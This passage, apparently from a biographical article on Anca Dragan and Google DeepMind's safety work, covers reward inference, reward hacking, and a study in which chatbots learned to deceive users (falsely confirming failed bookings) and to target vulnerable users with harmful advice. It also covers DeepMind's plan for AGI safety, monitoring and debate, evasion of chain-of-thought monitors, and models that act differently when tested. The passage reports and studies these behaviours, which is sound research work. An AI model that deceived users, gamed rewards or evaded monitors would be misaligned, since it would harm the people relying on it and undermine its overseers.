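Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, fails as well. A person who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its opposite, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Some absurd explanations are even shorter than the sensible one, for example that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A robot therefore needs assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and it can't get them from behaviour alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on who is being irrational.

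Dragan's group accepted the proof and asked how much a robot has to assume. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated person while also inferring the reward. They assumed that the person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They then added either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows the reward on some of the tasks. Their twelve simulated people included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, half of them with random noise in their choices. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a robot could earn using the reward it had inferred:

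| Assumption about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Planner learned, starting from near-optimal | 86% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Planner learned with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The other rows favour learning, but the neural network was a poor planner. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning program scored 98 per cent and the network trained on known rewards scored 87 per cent. The exact program did better for all six noise-free people, but scored 9 per cent for two of the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that robots would need a mixture of learning and known facts about human biases.

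People's biases can also help a robot infer what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver behind a slow car. A far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed, so a robot learns nothing about her preference. A short-sighted driver overtakes if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. In their simulations, most types of bias could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the robot had the right model of the bias. If the robot treated the bias as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. A robot that modelled the right type of bias but was slightly wrong about its strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

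These results make the objection less damaging in practice, because a fairly weak assumption about competence rules out the absurd explanations. But they all come from simulated people whose biases the researchers had programmed. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is far more complex than any of the standard models.

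### When a proxy stops working

In RLHF, a chatbot usually learns from a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan wrote that these models fail to capture people's values, partly because they learn confounding variables that are easier to learn and partly because they misinterpret feedback. The learned reward is therefore a proxy for those values, and a system that optimises it hard enough may start reward hacking.

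Reward hacking is hard to define because not every bad result from a wrong reward counts. A system trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will do terribly, but it hasn't hacked a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, solve this by starting from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reward training. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did.

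One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars try to reduce everyone's travel time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, in normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter travel times. But the cars that optimised average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation between speed and travel time came from traffic without such blockages.

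The remedy is to penalise the new policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Let $r$ be the correlation, $\Delta \tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

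where $\chi^2$ measures how much more often the new policy reaches particular situations and actions than the base policy does. If $r = 0.8$, the proxy has gained one standard deviation and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

Developers of chatbots already use a similar penalty, called a KL penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss the problem when decisions build on each other. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step ended up with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation, and they use $\chi^2$ because it punishes very unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does. The table gives the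 true reward in four simulations, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

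Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the new one did best where decisions build on each other. The evidence for chatbots is weaker. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so only the switch from KL to $\chi^2$ could matter. The improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs with KL, and the "true" reward was a larger reward model rather than people's judgement. The table also reports the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who can't see the true reward would have to estimate.

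Like the cautious robot in Lavaland, a policy trained this way stays close to what is familiar. It also gives up some of the same benefits, because a good new strategy looks as unusual as a loophole.

### When the machine can change what people want

The work described so far assumes there is one fixed true reward to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, with Dragan as last author) extends the Markov decision process so that a person's preferences, represented by a reward function, can change from step to step, partly in response to what the machine does.

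In their main example, a system can leave a user called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Once he believes in them, he rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it loses 100 points at the first step, regains them at the second and is ahead from the third. It therefore gets the highest total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, which he didn't want at first but will later approve of.

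Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he is already a believer when the system first interacts with him, it will act to keep him one. Using his final preferences gives the system an even stronger incentive to persuade him. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF, in which people judge an answer after it has affected them. Making the system more short-sighted prevents slow manipulation but encourages clickbait, which earns reward immediately but loses the user's trust later.

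Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either encouraged unwanted influence in some cases or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows only policies that every possible version of Bob would consider at least as good as having no system. In his case, that means the system does nothing. They doubt there is a single correct answer, but point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

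In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues, again with Dragan as last author, looked for this kind of influence in language models. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In other tasks, it learned to encourage harmful choices when the user would reward it for doing so.

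Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of making one, which is harder to detect.

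No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. Their argument depends only on a small minority of real users giving ratings like these. They also cite a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which chatbots trained with RLHF learned to mislead real human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system maximising a fixed objective about outcomes will nevertheless tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers provide an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The main condition is that nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, so a clumsy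 system does little harm, but a highly capable one with a slightly wrong objective can reach extreme outcomes. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results.

The proof covers both written and learned rewards, but it assumes that the objective stays fixed while the system acts on it. It wouldn't apply to a system that kept revising its estimate of the true reward, as inverse reward design suggests. Such a system would still need human feedback that it hadn't distorted.

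## Dragan's safety work and public views at Google DeepMind

Since 2024, part of Dragan's job at Google DeepMind has been to get human feedback that an AI system hasn't distorted. FAR.AI's profile lists her as Director, AI Safety and Alignment, but it is undated, and her title may have changed since Google reorganised its AI leadership in August 2026.

Her organisation works on current products as well as long-term risk. An unsigned online biography describes her teams as responsible for the safety of present and future Gemini models. The role in a DeepMind job advert, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, involves coordinating both Gemini's safety and research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AGI Safety and Alignment Team does that research. FAR.AI lists its lead as Rohin Shah, who worked with Dragan on the *Overcooked* study. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*,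 Shah and Farquhar (2026) call the team the main DeepMind group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Dragan co-wrote the team's previous summary, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), but isn't listed as an author of this one.

### Her views on AGI and risk

In January 2017, Dragan was an assistant professor at Berkeley and had just signed the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference on beneficial AI. She was worried because researchers defined an AI agent as something that maximises a known utility function (here, the same as a reward function), but, as she said in Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), even AI experts find such functions very hard to write. She expected robots to optimise whatever people told them to, with surprising results, rather than to revolt. She proposed making the agent uncertain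 about its objective, as in assistance games and inverse reward design.

She had the same doubt about laws. Nobody can imagine every future situation, so a law may fail to match what its writers intended, just as a reward function does. She thought mathematical proofs of safety were difficult for a similar reason. For example, designers might require a robot to obey every order to turn off, but a clever enough robot might find a way to stop people from giving the order.

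Her statement for the Future of Life Institute is undated, but it lists her as an associate professor, so she probably wrote it after the interview. She said she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI "anytime soon". She also thought that capable but narrow AI tools could have catastrophic side effects, so her case for safety research didn't depend on AGI being close.

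By April 2025 she had put her name to a much shorter timeline. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years". Because this was a company post with four authors, it doesn't show how confident she was, and it doesn't explain why her view had changed. The post also said that a coordinated international approach to governance was critical, whereas in 2017 she had mostly stressed how hard it is to write good rules.

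Her view of objectives changed much less. The post's example of misalignment is an AI that, when asked for cinema tickets, hacks the booking system to take occupied seats. A few months later, in her ICML talk, Dragan still described choosing what to optimise as the harder problem.

### The 2025 plan for AGI safety

The post introduced a much longer paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), on which Dragan was the last of thirty authors. The paper describes how DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm, meaning harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Companies can handle most risks by releasing a technology gradually and fixing what goes wrong. When the harm could be severe, they can't wait for the first accident, so they have to prepare before there is clear evidence of the danger.

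The post defines AGI loosely, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The paper sets a higher bar, "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It also makes several assumptions about how such a system will arise:

- Developers will build it with roughly today's methods, and nothing fundamental will stop it from surpassing people. Human overseers will therefore need help from AI.
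- It could plausibly arrive by 2030, so the safety measures have to fit into current training methods and be ready at short notice.
- AI may speed up AI research, leaving people little time to react.
- Capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them.

The plan depends most on the last assumption. Shah and colleagues expect to test their methods on each generation of models and find the flaws before the next one, instead of trying to protect against arbitrarily capable systems. This approach allows for very fast progress, as long as it comes in steps small enough to test and the testing keeps pace.

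The paper groups the risks by their cause, because different causes call for different remedies:

| Risk area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure | A hostile user |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, for instance by giving a convincing answer it knows is wrong | A hostile AI |
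| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it, for instance by overloading a power line that needs maintenance | A complicated world |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture |

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can't create alone.

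This division shifts the focus from much of Dragan's earlier research. The robot in the lava example doesn't know that its designer would object, so its error looks more like a mistake than misalignment in the paper's sense. The paper mainly concerns systems that know what their developers want and do something else. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because Shah and colleagues use "knowing" very broadly, to include a model with an instinctive bias and one that training has led to believe a harmful action is good.

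### Preventing misuse

To guard against misuse, DeepMind first assesses whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Its researchers work out how an attack might happen, build tests that require the same abilities, and set a score above which the model needs safeguards. A model that scores below that is safe from that kind of misuse because it lacks the ability.

If the model crosses the threshold, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use the dangerous abilities, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A red team, testers acting as attackers, then tries to defeat these measures. Real attackers may put in far more effort, so the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is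 needed to relate this to the overall risk.

DeepMind applies this procedure through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing its most advanced models and adding safeguards. Shah and Farquhar say it was the first such framework at any company to include a section on misalignment. A later version added harmful manipulation as a risk.

### Training an aligned model and limiting the damage

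The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers try to train a model that pursues the right goals, and they also build protections that should work if the training fails.

Training a model requires people who can tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes difficult once the model knows more than they do. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37, even expert Go players didn't realise how good it was. Amplified oversight uses AI to help people judge such difficult cases. It aims for judgments as good as those a person would reach if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think.

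One method is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Suppose a model writes a long program for calculating drug doses and can detect that one line confuses two units (the example and its numbers are not from the paper). It earns 1 point if the judge finds no flaw, loses 1 point if the judge finds the error, and earns 0.6 points if it reports the error itself. A judge working alone finds the error 10 per cent of the time, so hiding it earns $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ points on average. This is more than the 0.6 points for reporting it, so training rewards hiding the error. If the other copy points to the faulty line and explains it, the judge might find the error 70 per cent of the time. Hiding it then earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points on average, so reporting it is better.

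In this example, honesty is the better strategy once the judge catches more than 20 per cent of errors. The off-switch game has a similar threshold for human error, and amplified oversight is a way to keep that error low as machines improve.

Debate can fail if a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent can't tell which part contains the flaw. Shah and Farquhar describe a variant in which the opponent gives a probability for each claim. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, which its own confusing argument makes impossible. Debate can also fail because of the human judge. In the team's fact-checking experiments, AI-generated evidence helped people a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust the AI too much and reduce their accuracy.

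Another technique, MONA, doesn't require the judge to detect the trick. It trains the model to look only one step ahead and rewards each step according to whether an overseer expects it to have good results. The model then has no incentive to prepare a reward hack that takes several steps. It can still carry out long plans, but only those whose benefits the overseer can foresee. This addresses part of the clickbait problem that Carroll and colleagues found with short-sighted systems.

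Even with a good judge, a model may behave badly in situations unlike those in its training. Robust training therefore involves searching for cases that cause failures and adding them to the training data.

If the model turns out misaligned anyway, Shah and colleagues would treat it like an employee who might be working against the company. It would have access only to what its task requires and would work in an isolated environment that keeps records. Other AI systems would monitor its actions and pass suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors or people. A red team can test these protections by training or instructing the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage and seeing how far it gets.

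Dragan's earlier ideas have mostly a supporting role in the paper. It recommends that models track their own uncertainty, check with the user before important irreversible actions, and pause after unexpectedly negative feedback. Developers would train this deference directly, whereas in the off-switch game it follows from the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Direct training doesn't require the true reward to be among the robot's hypotheses, but the deference has to carry over to situations that training didn't cover.

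### Keeping the reasoning readable

Current language models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that people can check this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They called this chance to monitor models fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Dragan was one of the paper's many authors, who came from several competing companies as well as universities and research institutes. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the lead author said that he wrote the paper with Balesni and that Shah was one of three advisers.

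Dragan argued for this more directly in *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026), an essay with Shah for the DeepMind Institute, a platform for ideas about AGI. They say the chain of thought lets people see an AI's reasoning and monitor it for scheming and deception, and they want to preserve that ability. The institute publishes essays as their authors' views rather than Google's official position.

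One objection is that the text may not show how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argued that written reasoning can be misleading and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised the same problem. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both the Barez paper and the one Dragan signed. The two positions are compatible because an incomplete account of a model's reasoning can still contain a warning, and Korbak and colleagues accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour.

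Shah and Farquhar give a stronger reply. They agree that chains of thought are often unfaithful, but say this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need them. Similarly, most people can work out 7 × 8 in their heads and write down any explanation they like, but they need paper to multiply 4,873 by 6,219, so their notes have to contain at least some of the real calculation. Many of the most worrying forms of misalignment would also require difficult reasoning. When the team tested the argument, models struggled to get past monitors on tasks that required a chain of thought.

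This shows that the relevant information must be somewhere in the text, but not that people can understand it. Shah and Farquhar also assume that models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing. Training could weaken that tendency, and a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The team has therefore developed a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a design allows outside the readable text.

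Evidence from 2026 suggests that the reply will get weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data could increase their control over the text. If models can solve harder problems without writing, fewer dangerous tasks will require them to reveal their reasoning. OpenAI called its measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. Micah Carroll, who had worked with Dragan on the *Overcooked* and changing-preferences papers, was one of the study's senior authors.

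The companies also agree on the principle, but its effect on their products is less visible. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended that developers publish tests of how monitorable their models are. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, by September, safety researchers were saying OpenAI's Astra model reasoned less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

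### What reached production by July 2026

The July 2026 summary shows that DeepMind started using some parts of the plan much sooner than others. Its protections against misuse now include probes, small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting Google to start developing such measures well before it needed them. Google also monitors AI agents that it uses internally.

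Amplified oversight is still mostly research. The team's work in this area is mostly experiments with debate, which it hasn't published yet. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the team used to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into understandable parts. These mostly failed to help with practical tasks, and the researchers now choose whichever methods solve a particular problem.

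The team used to avoid working on Gemini's everyday alignment problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks today's models may be similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other. This brings its work closer to the product side of Dragan's organisation.

Testing for misalignment remains difficult. In one investigation, apparent attempts at self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions. In another, Gemini behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the test as one of strategic skill. Shah and Farquhar say that a test able to catch a deliberately deceptive model would be hugely important but seems very hard to build. Without one, a deceptive model could get the same good results as an aligned model.

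### Criticism of Google's safety work

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures are not enough without governance, which is at least as important. If only one company blocks misuse, an attacker can switch to another company's model. Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and a co-author of the paper, said in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that the technology "can and should be regulated".

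Critics have also questioned how Google organises its safety work. In August 2026 the company was concentrating its AI leadership in California to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

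People inside the company feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's access. The team doesn't appear to be Dragan's organisation, despite the DIGITIMES headline. The 2025 post she co-signed names Helen King as senior director of responsibility. This is only limited reassurance, because the Frontier Safety Framework now relies on many teams across Google.

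Google says in *AI Responsibility Update 2026* that a launch review forum at DeepMind approves each model release, and that an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, provides further oversight. The forum keeps the approval of new models within DeepMind, but these arrangements don't show whether the people assessing the risks can work independently of a department whose job includes lobbying.
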